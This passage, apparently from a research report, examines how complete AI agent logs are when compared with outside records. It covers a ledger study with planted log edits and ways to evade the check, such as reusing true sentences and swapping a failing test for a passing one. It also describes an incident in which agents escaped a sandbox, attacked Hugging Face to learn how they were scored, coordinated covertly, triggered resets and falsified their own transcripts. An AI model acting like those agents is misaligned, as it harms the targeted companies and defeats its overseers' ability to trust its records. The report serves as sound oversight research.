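3. The two agents must always agree, so the other agent must also mark it as settled even if the last message is lost.
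4. The last message therefore makes no difference, and the agents could leave it out.
5. The same argument applies to the message before it, and so on, until no messages remain.

Under the rule, the agents would then mark a job as settled without ever communicating, which defeats the rule's purpose. Acknowledgements are still useful because each one that arrives confirms an earlier message, but the last message in any exchange stays unconfirmed.

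In the middle of a run, later messages usually resolve the doubt. A reply that quotes a message proves that the message arrived. Alibaba's call numbers allow a similar inference because each number includes the number of the call that led to it. If the data contain calls 0.2 and 0.2.1.1, call 0.2.1 must have taken place between them, even if every entry for it is missing. Huye and colleagues could use this to restore missing calls inside a chain, but they note that entries missing after the last recorded call cannot be detected.

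A large system can have many of these unconfirmed messages. Ten agents that all communicate with one another form 45 pairs, and each pair has its own last message. An investigator should set these messages aside as undecided unless a queue or another outside record shows what happened to them.

The same uncertainty affects tool calls, where it can be expensive. If an agent requests a payment and the connection breaks before any reply, the payment may or may not have gone through. An accurate log entry would be "sent, no reply". If the harness logs "failed", that entry is a guess, and it will conflict with the payment company's record if the payment did go through, even though nobody has hidden anything.

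### How many alarms are real

Omissions may be rare compared with innocent mismatches, in which case an unmatched entry is only weak evidence of an omission. Suppose that agents have 100,000 interactions and one log omits 0.1% of them, or 100. Comparing it with a second record finds 95% of these omissions, which gives 95 true alarms. Of the other 99,900 interactions, 1% fail to match for innocent reasons, which gives 999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real omissions.

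In general, let p be the share of interactions omitted, s the share of omissions that the comparison finds, and f the share of the remaining interactions that fail to match innocently. Then:

share of alarms that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Finding more of the omissions barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if the comparison found all 100, that share would still be about 9%, because the 999 false alarms would remain. Reducing the innocent mismatches helps far more, as the next table shows.

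| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Innocent mismatches fall to 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Innocent mismatches rise to 10% | 95 | 9,990 | 1% |
| Omissions rise to 1% | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| Third record with independent errors | 90 | 50 | 64% |
| Third record that shares many of the errors | 90 | 500 | 15% |

In the last two rows, the investigator checks every alarm against a third record, such as the queue's list of deliveries. In both rows, this check confirms 95% of the real omissions. If the third record's errors are independent of those in the other two, the check might also rule out 95% of the false alarms, leaving about 50. If the third record has the same garbled identifiers as one of the others, the check might rule out only half of the false alarms.

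Investigators can often clear false alarms in groups. If one harness strips the zeros from its identifiers, a single correction may clear hundreds of alarms. It makes sense to sort unmatched entries by harness, type and hour before examining them individually.

Nobody knows p in advance, but an investigator can estimate the share of real alarms directly by examining a random sample. If 5 of 50 sampled alarms are real, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 21%. To estimate f, the investigator can run the agents on a test task while recording everything independently, and count how many correctly logged interactions fail to match.

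The calculation also shows that an interaction that raises no alarm is rarely an omission. In the original example, almost 99,000 interactions raise no alarm, and the first record omits only 5 of them, or about 1 in 20,000. That low rate depends on the second record containing nearly all the interactions that the first one omits.

### Mismatch rates where both sides report

The 1% rate of innocent mismatches in the example is an assumption. Measured rates have often been much higher, but they come from financial firms and ordinary software, not AI agents.

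Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. ESMA reported that the share of open derivatives trades in which one party's report could not be paired with a report from the other party fell from about 30% in mid-2024 to between 10% and 12% at the end of 2025. In a webinar on the report, ESMA counted 184,000 reporting parties and 13.8 billion reported events.

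Loans of cash and securities go unmatched more often. The unmatched share was about 45% in early 2024. S&P Global (2025) gives ESMA's figure for the end of that year as 35%, and by late 2025 it was about 28%. The details agree even less often. ESMA's comparison of the loan terms failed for 50% to 64% of loans over the two years. For collateral, the assets a borrower pledges as security, the failure rate was still about 65% in late 2025.

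Some of these reports lack a partner because a firm failed to report, so the rate of innocent mismatches must be lower than the published figures. Many of the problems were also fixable. After new reporting rules for derivatives took effect in 2024, national regulators contacted 86 reporting firms about 228 problems. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half for 149 of those problems.

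Alibaba's records are closer to agents' logs because they cover programs calling other programs. For the two most common kinds of direct call, the caller and the program it calls should each produce an entry. Huye and colleagues examined 12 hours of data from 2021 and 12 hours from 2022. The data is grouped into traces, each containing all the calls made to answer one request. At least one call lacked one of its two entries in 99.48% of the 2021 traces and 85.77% of the 2022 traces. The researchers attribute the inconsistencies in the data to lost entries and reused call numbers, based on Alibaba's answers to users' questions.

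These percentages are shares of traces, and the share of individual calls with a missing entry could be much lower. If each call had a 10% chance of lacking an entry, a 30-call trace would have a 96% chance of missing at least one. Even a low rate per call produces many mismatches at Alibaba, where *Complexity at Scale* (Winchester, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counted 97 billion calls in the 14 days of data from 2022.

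Logging each call twice also limited the damage from a lost entry, because the surviving entry still showed which program called which. Huye and colleagues wrote Casper, a program that uses such duplicated information to repair the traces. It raised the share of traces with a complete structure from 58% to 84% in the 2021 data, and from 86% to 99% in the 2022 data.

AI agents' logs could have fewer mismatches than either system. A company that runs all its own agents can make every harness copy the same message identifier, which is much harder to arrange among 184,000 separate parties. But agents that belong to different companies may have no common format and no regulator to make anyone correct errors. In the example above, if their logs mismatched for innocent reasons 10% of the time, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

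### What to ask about an unmatched entry

The most efficient order is to start with the explanations that are quickest to check and leave accusations until last:

1. Should the other record contain this interaction, given what it covers, how it samples and how long it keeps entries?
2. Do both records cover the time of the interaction, with some allowance for slow delivery?
3. Is there a similar unmatched entry on the other side?
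4. Do many unmatched entries have the same harness, type or hour in common?
5. Is there evidence that the message arrived, such as a delivery record, an acknowledgement or a reply that depends on it?
6. If it was the last message between the two parties, can any outside record show what happened to it?
7. Does a third record, with independent errors, contain the interaction?
8. Which log is wrong, and did a fault or a person cause the error?

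## How much do tool, API and model-provider records reveal?

In the lamp example, the payment API's record showed the £310 payment missing from the buyer's log. Tools and outside services provide good second records because the harness doesn't write them, so a fault in the harness won't usually affect them. But each tool or service records only the part of a run that passes through it. The next table shows what an investigator could expect to find in five kinds of record.

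| Record | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway (a program that tool calls must pass through) | Each call, with its details, and the tool's reply | Calls that the harness refused to send, and actions taken by another route |
| Outside API, such as a payment company's | Requests that arrived, and what the service did about them | Requests that never arrived, and often which agent sent a request |
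| Process and file monitor on the agent's computer | Programs that started, whether they reported success, and files that changed | What the model wrote, and usually what the programs printed |
| Network proxy between the harness and the model | Every request to the model and every reply | Whether the harness carried out the calls in a reply |
| Model provider's stored calls | The same requests and replies, in another company's hands | The same as the proxy, plus any calls that the provider doesn't keep |

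The model provider records a model's request to make a payment, and the payment company records the payment itself. If the provider has a request to pay supplier B but the payment company has no matching payment on record, the harness may have refused the call, or the call may have been lost. If the payment company recorded a payment but the provider has no request for it, something other than that model probably made the payment, perhaps the harness, a person, or another agent that uses the same account.

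A proxy's record is this detailed only if the proxy can read the traffic. Most internet traffic is encrypted, and a proxy that cannot decrypt it records little more than addresses, times and sizes.

### What agent frameworks keep

Agent frameworks do not provide such a record themselves. Dai and colleagues audited the source code of sixteen frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that thirteen kept nothing an outsider could check. The other three kept logs that allow entries to be added but not changed or removed, but the frameworks wrote these logs themselves. One log had a checksum, which its framework also computed.

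A language model audited the frameworks by reading each one's code three times, and it had to quote the file and line behind every verdict. A second model, from another company, reached the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave the other partial credit where the first had given none. Neither model found a framework that met the standard. Two people rechecked a sample of 33 findings from the audit and agreed with 26, just under the 80% threshold the researchers had set. The sample did not include this finding, so it rests on the models' reading of the code.

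The audit covered only frameworks with public source code, which excluded Anthropic's Claude Code. It also did not cover the gateways and proxies that a company may have installed around its agents.

### A ledger outside the harness

To test what an outside record can reveal, Dai and colleagues kept their ledger where every harness has to call the model and act on the computer. A proxy recorded every request to the model and every reply, and a monitor recorded the programs that started and the files that changed.

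A separate process writes the ledger, and the database lets it add rows but not change or delete them. The rows form a hash chain, and a public timestamping service timestamps the latest row. Another program copies the harness's log as it grows, so comparing the log with the copy exposes any later edit.

The proxy delayed each model call by about a millisecond. The ledger's contents were 1.08 times the size of the logs, but the version the researchers ran took up 2.78 times as much space as the logs. It was larger because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole log at every step, and the copying program kept each rewrite.

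The researchers then compared the ledger and the log in both directions:

- omissions = units in the ledger that are not in the log
- additions = units in the log that are neither in the ledger nor exempt

A unit is one piece of text, one tool call or one tool output. The check for additions catches rewrites as well as fabrications, because a rewritten unit no longer matches anything in the ledger. Each unit has to match the text of a single ledger row, so a false entry assembled from parts of two true ones fails the check.

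The ledger does not list text shorter than 20 characters as a unit, so the check for omissions cannot report it missing. In 140 runs with the model DeepSeek V4, this excluded 12 of 2,144 model calls, such as a command to display a small file. The share could be much larger for agents that send one another short messages like "approved" and "done".

The check for additions needs exemptions because harnesses legitimately write some entries that never pass to or from the model. For example, at the end of a run, the harness mini-swe-agent adds a note that the last action was not executed. Without an exemption, the check would flag that note as fabricated.

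The final list had seven kinds of exemption, each defined by an entry's position in the log's structure rather than its wording. An early draft for the harness aider would have exempted any text that contained aider's standard error messages. The researchers dropped it because a false entry containing one of those messages could have escaped the check.

### How many planted changes the checks found

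The tests used five harnesses for programming agents: aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent. The researchers ran each harness twice on each of fourteen tasks, with at most seven minutes per attempt. They repeated the runs with models from different companies, then copied the logs and deleted, rewrote or added one unit in each copy.

The tests below ran the checks on one log at a time, as an auditor would, without the unaltered original for comparison. The table shows how many of the planted changes the checks found.

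| Runs | Omissions | Rewrites | Fabrications | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 28 of 28 | 38 of 43 | 109 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 16 of 17 | 19 of 19 | 64 of 66 |
| GPT-5.5, cline and opencode | 21 of 21 | 10 of 12 | 21 of 23 | 52 of 56 |

Across the three sets, the checks found 93 of 95 omissions (98%). The conditions were easy in one respect, because each altered log was missing exactly one unit and the ledger was complete.

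The check for additions falsely flagged 37 of 115 unaltered DeepSeek logs when it used only the three kinds of exemption the researchers had named before reading the logs. With all seven kinds, it flagged 1. Most of the 37 were flagged because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so it is in the log but not in the model traffic. The researchers had foreseen this for cline but not for two other harnesses, and they extended the exemption after seeing the results. The rate of 1 in 115 is therefore partly due to fitting the rules to these logs.

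The GPT-5.5 runs were a fairer test because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the first run. The check for additions flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs from aider, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent, and none of the 56 from cline and opencode, which the researchers ran later under the same rules. With no false alarms in 140 logs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%.

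A check that never flagged anything would also produce no false alarms. To rule this out, the researchers compared 199 unaltered logs with the ledger of a run on a different task, and the check flagged all 199.

The check for omissions reported missing units in some of the unaltered GPT-5.5 logs, and those units really were missing. SWE-agent had dropped tool calls in 15 of the 84 logs. Cline had stored a shortened version of a long file in 6 of the 28 cline logs, although the model had received the full file.

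The result for opencode depended on reading the log's format correctly. Opencode keeps its log in a database, but the altered copies existed only as text exports with extra characters inserted around quotation marks and line breaks. The researchers' preregistered scoring program could not interpret those characters, so it found only 3 of the 8 omissions and reported between 7 and 36 messages missing from each unaltered export. After the researchers decoded the exports, the same check found all 8 omissions and raised no false alarms. The table uses the result from the decoded exports.

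### Omissions that nobody planted

The tool calls missing from SWE-agent's logs are the best evidence that the method finds real omissions, because the comparison first revealed them. GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls in its 28 runs, and 37 of them (9%) were missing from the logs. SWE-agent had refused 21 because the model sent them in the same reply as other calls, and 14 because they included a time limit. The researchers could not explain the other two. The ledger contained the refusals because they appeared in the next request to the model.

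The check performed less well on these omissions than on the planted ones. It flagged 15 of the 19 logs with missing calls (79%), and those 15 accounted for 28 of the 37 missing calls. An investigator who expects to find 98% of omissions, based on the planted tests, may therefore be too optimistic.

The model also affected how often SWE-agent's logs were misleading. The checks found misleading logs in 4 of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 tends to add the time limit that SWE-agent rejects. A company's logs could therefore become less complete after it switches to a new model, even if its logging software stays the same.

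Such gaps were uncommon in the other harnesses. Of the 365 unaltered logs that the researchers compared with the ledger, 33 would have misled a reader. Of those, 31 came from SWE-agent, and the other two were aider logs that lacked a summary the model had written.

Leaving the refused calls out of SWE-agent's log hid what the model had tried to do, so an investigator relying on the log could wrongly conclude that the model had never attempted a forbidden command. The omissions hid no deleted files or sent emails, because the refused calls never ran.

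### Actions that the model traffic does not contain

The omission figures cover only exchanges between the harness and the model. The ledger also lists programs that started and files that changed, but the omission check does not compare those rows with the log, because the logs have no corresponding entries. If a harness started a program on its own, the ledger would list it but the check would not report it. This is probably the study's most important limit for someone looking for an unlogged email or payment, because the 98% does not measure how often the method would find one.

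In one experiment, the record of programs exposed a false test result that the model traffic could not reveal. Dai and colleagues altered mini-swe-agent so that when a test of the agent's code failed, the harness replaced the output with a passing result before either the model or the log received it. The next request to the model included the false result, so the proxy recorded it too, and the log matched the model traffic.

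The monitor had recorded the test program's exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure. The researchers' check looked for tests that the log showed as passed but the exit code showed as failed. The altered harness had a failing result to replace in 11 of 14 runs, and the check flagged all 11. It flagged none of 14 runs with the unaltered harness.

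An exit code shows only whether the program reported success. If a program ended normally and the harness then changed a price in its output from £310 to £31, the exit code would still be 0.

Comparing a log with the model traffic can also miss changes to the last output of a run. In one of the altered GPT-5.5 logs, the researchers had changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the final tool output, and the comparison missed it. The check exempts final outputs to avoid false alarms, so it doesn't examine them. An exit code can reveal a false pass, but it can't recover the original text.

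### Entries that repeat something true

The standard check for additions only confirms that a unit's text appears somewhere in the ledger. Suppose a model writes "all the tests now pass" after its first change to a program, and its second change breaks the program. A harness could copy that sentence to the end of the log, where it would be false, and the copy would still pass the check because the model wrote those words earlier.

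Dai and colleagues found this gap by giving a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's contents. They asked it to add one false entry to each of 50 logs without triggering the check, and later repeated this with another 50 logs. The check caught all 65 entries that used newly written text but passed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence.

The stricter version of the check, which allows each unit only one partner, missed 12 of the 16 reused sentences in the first round. It still allowed whole messages to repeat, because harnesses sometimes store the same message twice. The researchers then changed one line so that only tool outputs could repeat. In the second round, the model had information about this change, and all 50 of its attempts failed. The stricter check raised false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered cline logs, while the standard check raised none.

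Repeated text can also hide omissions, because the omission check searches the whole log for a unit's text and misses a deletion if another copy survives. In an earlier test on the Claude Sonnet 5 logs, the check missed 14 changes to text that the ledger held. In 12 of those cases, the log contained a second copy of the text.

### The provider's own copy

The ledger's trustworthiness depends on the organisation that runs it, because the database's owner could disable the protections and rewrite the rows. The researchers assumed that this organisation was honest. The harness had no such access in the GPT-5.5 runs. It could not write to the monitor's part of the ledger, and its only route to the network was the recording proxy. No connection by another route succeeded.

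A dishonest operator cannot rewrite the model provider's copy. For the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls and compared them with the ledger. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and both checks gave the same results on the provider's copies.

The provider's records of the later runs were less complete. The provider returned copies of 192 of cline's 268 calls (72%) and 234 of opencode's 316 (74%). Unlike the other three harnesses, these two receive replies piece by piece as the model writes them. Every copy the provider returned matched the ledger, but about a quarter of the calls had no outside copy.

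The researchers looked up each copy by the call's identifier, within 24 hours of the run. This method can confirm calls that an investigator already knows about, but it can't reveal a call that is also missing from the ledger, because nobody would have its identifier. To find such a call, an investigator would need the provider to list every call from the account, or at least state the total on its bill. The comparison also involved only one provider, and others may keep less data or delete it sooner.

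### From one agent to several

Every run in the study had a single agent, so applying its results to groups of agents requires further assumptions.

Each agent would need its own identity in the outside records, but agents often share one. OpenAI's technical report on a security incident in July 2026 gives an example. OpenAI was testing agents in an isolated environment where they could install software only through an internal package server, and many of the workloads used the same credential for that server. A log that identifies users by credential would show what those agents did as a group, but an investigator would need other clues, such as network addresses, to tell them apart. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after agents had used it to gain administrator access.

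Agents would also have to pass a shared identifier along with each task they hand over. Nian and colleagues describe a log in which agent B calls an outside API and receives sensitive data. The log records B's call but not that agent A gave B the task. Even if every entry in the log matches the API's record, an investigator can't tell who started the chain.

To be checked against outside records, messages between agents would have to pass through something that records them. If one model writes a message and another reads it, the message should appear twice in the model traffic, in the sender's reply and in the receiver's next prompt. But the check for additions doesn't read prompts, because in a single-agent run no outside record can confirm what a harness put there. One of the five fabrications it missed in the DeepSeek logs was in a prompt. With several agents, the sender's traffic could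 confirm a message in the receiver's prompt, though the study did not test this. Messages that one harness sends to another without a model reading or writing them would appear only in a record such as a queue's.

False alarms were rare, but they might be more common in longer runs. The GPT-5.5 runs averaged about nine model calls each, and the results do not rule out a false alarm in one of every 200 logs of that length. At that rate, a log 100 times as long would have a 39% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). A system with hundreds of agents, each with a log that long, would produce false alarms in nearly every run.

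In the study, one operator ran the harness and kept the ledger. If the agents belonged to several companies, each company would have to keep a ledger and let the others, or an independent investigator, read it.

### A counterpart outside the organisation

In the July incident, OpenAI's agents escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no access to OpenAI's logs and did not know whose agents they were, so it had to work out what happened from other records.

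Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company's monitoring software flagged the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The agents produced a timeline and a list of the credentials involved in hours, when this would usually have taken days. At that point the company still didn't know which model was behind the attack.

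Hugging Face's later timeline explains where the log of actions came from, which the disclosure does not, in a summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents had taken over a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, on another company's infrastructure and used it as their base. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the attack. It used those logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, and correlated them with records from its own API and the machines that process its datasets.

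The reconstruction therefore needed both Hugging Face's own records and a record from the attacker's side. The agents had administrator control of the sandbox and could have altered its logs, so the matching entries in Hugging Face's records made the reconstruction more credible. Hugging Face's figure counts only the actions it could recover, and others may have left no surviving entry in either place.

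OpenAI's logs may well have contained the same events. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement, on 21 July, that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. It confirmed that Hugging Face had already begun its reconstruction when the two teams made contact. According to the technical report, OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts about activity in the test environment on 27 June and 5 July, and detected suspicious activity again on 19 July. None of this suggests that entries were missing from OpenAI's logs.

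Nobody had yet connected the two companies' records. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises the account OpenAI gave at a security conference. After the disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face again, asking it to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's own investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. The credentials were the shared identifier that let investigators match the two sets of records.

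## How complete were the logs when investigators traced messages among 1,200 agents?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a program by using a particular flaw. OpenAI writes that it intends agents in most of its training and tests to stay isolated from one another. But these agents all used Artifactory, the internal package server mentioned earlier, and on 8 July some of them worked out how to leave messages there. About 1,200 agents went on to use this improvised message board. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to trick the program they expected to score them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

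OpenAI then let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) compared the messages on the agents' message board with the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, to find out how much of the agents' activity the transcripts contained. The agents had set up the board themselves and nobody had planned to use it as evidence, whereas Dai and colleagues had tested one agent at a time against a ledger designed for the purpose.

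### The board and the transcripts

Agents posted messages by creating directories in Artifactory's cache and using the text as the directory name. The first message was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA", a request for help with a flaw that the agent could not exploit. Agents began their messages with "zz", probably because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order, which put those messages at the top.

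OpenAI copied the contents of this part of the cache on 20 July. The copy contained about 20 million files and directories, of which 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz". Messages had a character limit, so agents split each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of entries, and these fragments made up 87% of the 1.2 million. The investigators grouped the fragments into 5,855 files, 1,366 of which were incomplete or damaged. They also identified about 63,000 ordinary messages. About 82,000 entries didn't fit any category, but most looked like more file fragments.

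The other record was a set of about 1,300 transcripts. Each covers one agent's run, including its tool calls and the reasoning the model wrote as it worked. Many are millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI selected 1,196 of the transcripts by searching the ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July for the name of the cache folder followed by "zz". The rest came from a smaller set that OpenAI had supplied earlier. Of the 1,196, an unreleased research model produced 1,074 and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol produced 122.

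Artifactory stored the messages and a separate logging system stored the transcripts, so a fault that cut a transcript short would leave the agent's messages on the board.

### Tracing 100 messages to their writers

Each message on the board should have a partner in a transcript, namely the tool call that created the directory. Wijk and colleagues tested this on a sample:

1. They drew 100 messages at random from those posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out files.
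2. For each message, an AI agent searched every transcript for the tool call that wrote it.
3. If the search failed, the AI agent tried other methods.
4. If it still found no tool call, it looked for the likely writer, using clues such as the name in the message and the subject.

Leaving out files kept the sample informative. A random draw from all 1.2 million entries would have produced about 87 file fragments and only a few ordinary messages, and several of the fragments could have come from a single large file. The exclusion also meant that the test did not check how well the transcripts account for the files.

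The report's table gives these results:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the tool call that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had wiped that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the tool call, for no known reason | 1 |
| Found an agent whose script probably sent the message, but not when | 1 |
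| Found no agent | 1 |

The table's rows add up to 101, although the sample contained 100 messages. In the report's text, 93 messages were traced to a tool call, six more were traced to an agent, and one was untraced. The table has seven in the middle group, so it probably counts one message twice. The likely duplicate, described in a footnote, is one of the three messages written after a transcript ends. It came from a background script that posted automatically whenever a certain program ran, so it fits both the row for transcripts that end too soon and the row for scripts. The figures in the text are therefore the ones to use.

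Identifying an agent by name is weaker evidence than finding its tool call, because any agent could post under any name, and agents began signing messages cryptographically only on 13 July. One agent admitted that it had impersonated another by accident. Still, once the investigators had the fuller set of transcripts, they found that a name usually belonged to one agent throughout.

### What a sample of 100 can support

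Wijk and colleagues conclude from the test that the agents in their dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain "a bit over 90%" of that activity. The first figure covers all activity by agents whose transcripts are in the dataset, while the second covers only the actions those transcripts still contain.

They give no margins of error, but these are easy to calculate. If a share p of n sampled messages passes a test, Wilson's formula gives an interval for the share among all messages:

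[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Investigators traced 99 of 100 sampled messages at least to an agent, which gives a 95% interval (z = 1.96) of 94.6% to 99.8%. "Well over 95%" fairly describes the best estimate, 99%, but the sample does not quite rule out a share slightly below 95%.

The investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to a tool call, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 97%. They reported the share as "a bit over 90%", which is more cautious than the measured 93%, but the true share could still be below 90%. With the same result in a sample of 1,000, the interval would have been 91% to 94%.

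Both percentages are shares of messages, and the shares of agents could be quite different. If the transcripts of 100 agents were missing and each agent had posted only five messages, their 500 messages would make up less than 1% of the 63,000 on the board. A random sample of 100 messages would then have a 45% chance of containing none of them. The test can therefore easily miss agents that mostly read, although it is good at finding missing transcripts from agents that posted often.

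### The test that exposed an incomplete dataset

An earlier round of tracing had a much worse result. When the investigators arrived at the end of July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts and a reconstructed set of about 150,000 board entries. They asked for more, and by the end of the visit they had about 285 transcripts and the full 1.2 million entries. OpenAI had chosen the 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address, the board's name or the flaws the agents exploited.

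Even if every one of those transcripts was relevant to the attack, other relevant transcripts could have been missing, and reading the set more carefully would not have shown whether any were. On 3 August the investigators proposed that OpenAI provide broader data, but said they could also continue with what they had if the report described the gaps in that data. OpenAI chose to continue because assembling everything requested would have taken much longer.

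On their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators drew 100 random messages and tried to trace them. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to a writer in the 285 transcripts. They therefore warned in the draft they sent to OpenAI on 7 August that they probably had records of only a minority of the activity related to the attack.

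OpenAI checked this result with a more detailed search for the same fifteen messages, which found six of them. OpenAI also drew 2,000 messages at random, kept about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. The next table compares the rounds.

| Transcripts | Messages | Traced to | Share traced | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 285, first search | 15 about the attack | Agent | 20% | 7% to 45% |
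| About 285, OpenAI's closer search | The same 15 | Agent | 40% | 20% to 64% |
| About 285, OpenAI's larger sample | About 300 about the attack | Agent | 25% | 20% to 30% |
| About 1,300 | 100 on any subject | Tool call | 93% | 86% to 97% |
| About 1,300 | 100 on any subject | Agent or tool call | 99% | 94.6% to 99.8% |

Fifteen messages were enough to show that the dataset was probably missing more than half of the attack, but too few to show whether it contained a tenth or nearly half. The larger sample confirmed that more than half was missing. On 12 August OpenAI told the investigators that their dataset contained roughly 30% of the activity and invited them back to work with a more complete one. The next day the investigators sent another proposal, listing what they would need to verify that the new dataset was complete. OpenAI agreed to most of it and supplied the 1,196 transcripts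 for the third visit on 15 and 16 August.

The difference between three and six of the fifteen reveals a second problem, because a search can miss a message that the transcripts do contain. The share traced is the product of two quantities:

share traced = coverage × share of covered messages that the search finds

The first search found three of at least six messages in the available transcripts, or at most half. OpenAI's larger search did better. If coverage was 30% and the search traced 25% of the messages, it found about five in six of those in the transcripts. A low result can come from missing transcripts, a weak search, or both, and only a better search can distinguish these causes. A high result is easier to interpret because, if the matches are correct, coverage of the sampled messages must be at least as high as the share traced.

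The additional transcripts changed the account of the incident as well as the coverage figure. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word in many messages, was a phase of some large project. The fuller dataset showed that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had given other agents hundreds of assignments. The investigators did not discover until the third visit that some agents had falsified tool calls in their own transcripts.

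### Why the search has to start from the board

In the lamp example, a search that started from the agents' logs missed both omissions. The same can happen when whole transcripts are missing. Suppose ten agents each post ten messages, and the transcripts of three agents are missing. An investigator who starts from the board finds 100 messages and cannot trace 30 of them to a transcript. An investigator who starts from the seven surviving transcripts finds 70 tool calls that wrote messages and all 70 messages on the board, so this check does not reveal that 30% of the activity is missing from the transcripts.

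Wijk and colleagues used both directions for different purposes. To work out what the agents were doing, they had a language model search the transcripts for the most important messages that each agent wrote and read. This produced a large collection of messages with their surrounding context, which made cryptic directory names much easier to understand. They note that the collection could not have revealed a missing transcript, because it included only messages found in the transcripts they had.

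The collection had about 110,000 messages that seemed distinct, far more than the board contained. Between 2% and 10% may have been duplicates. The investigators think a larger part of the excess came from messages that agents tried to post but couldn't, for example because they exceeded the character limit. A tool call with no matching message on the board may therefore be a failed attempt to post rather than a message that someone deleted.

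Checking whether each message recorded as posted in the transcripts also appears on the board could still help find deletions. If an agent's tool call returned success but the board has no such message, somebody may have removed it. The investigators did not report a systematic search of this kind. They looked in the transcripts for attempts to edit or delete messages and found several, none of which succeeded.

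### Where the missing activity went

Of the six messages traced only to an agent, five have a known or likely cause. The transcript entries for two were lost in container resets. A container is the isolated environment where an agent's commands run. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state, erasing the latest part of its transcript and its memory of that period, but the messages it had already posted stayed on the board. Both messages came from the same agent, which later wrote in its reasoning that it had found messages it did not remember sending.

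The other three messages come from agents whose transcripts seem to stop too early. The messages appeared on the board about 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after the transcripts end. The last is the one that a background script sent. The script could run only while the container was running, so the agent was probably still active too. But the container may have kept running after the agent stopped, in which case the transcript would be complete.

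These early endings are hard to recognise from the transcripts alone, because many agents really did stop early. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process shut them down, but did not examine the ends of those runs. A transcript that stops at 01:30 could be complete, while one that stops at another time might be missing its last hours. Investigators can detect the loss if the agent posted on the board after its transcript ends, but an agent that posted nothing more would leave no such evidence.

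The investigators also estimated the loss from resets without tracing any messages. They took the resets whose length they could estimate with some confidence and assumed that the rest were similar. From this, they calculated that resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time, counted from when each agent first found the board. They considered this figure too high and lowered it to between 3% and 4%. OpenAI redacted the reasons for this adjustment to protect its intellectual property, so outsiders cannot check it.

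The tracing test is consistent with the lower figure but supports it only weakly, because two lost messages out of 100 give an interval from 0.6% to 7%. The two methods also measure different things, since an agent might post many messages in one hour and none in the next.

Because the resets came in waves, the transcripts may have lost much more than the average of 4% in some of the hours just before the breakthrough that set off the main attack. One wave came late on 9 July, and two larger ones came late on 10 July and early on 11 July. The breakthrough came at about 04:40 on 11 July, only hours after the larger waves. Some agents had tried to trigger resets on purpose, which could have let them erase evidence, but the investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July.

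The dataset contained over 90% of the agents' activity, but most transcripts were missing a little. Investigators therefore can't assume from the overall figure that a given agent's transcript covers a particular hour.

### Putting times on the actions

The board entries had timestamps, but the transcripts gave only an approximate start and end time for each run. OpenAI said it could not recover the times of individual actions with the time and computing power available. The investigators reconstructed those times because they needed them to order events across hundreds of agents.

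The investigators began with moments when an agent happened to learn the real time, for instance by running a command that prints the date or receiving a fresh reply from a web server. A program checked that each time came from the tool call in question and discarded times that contradicted the order of the transcript. In some cases, the investigators also used the time of an agent's first message on the board as a fixed point.

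For actions between two fixed points, the investigators assumed that every step took equally long. If steps a and b took place at known times t_a and t_b, the estimated time of step k between them is:

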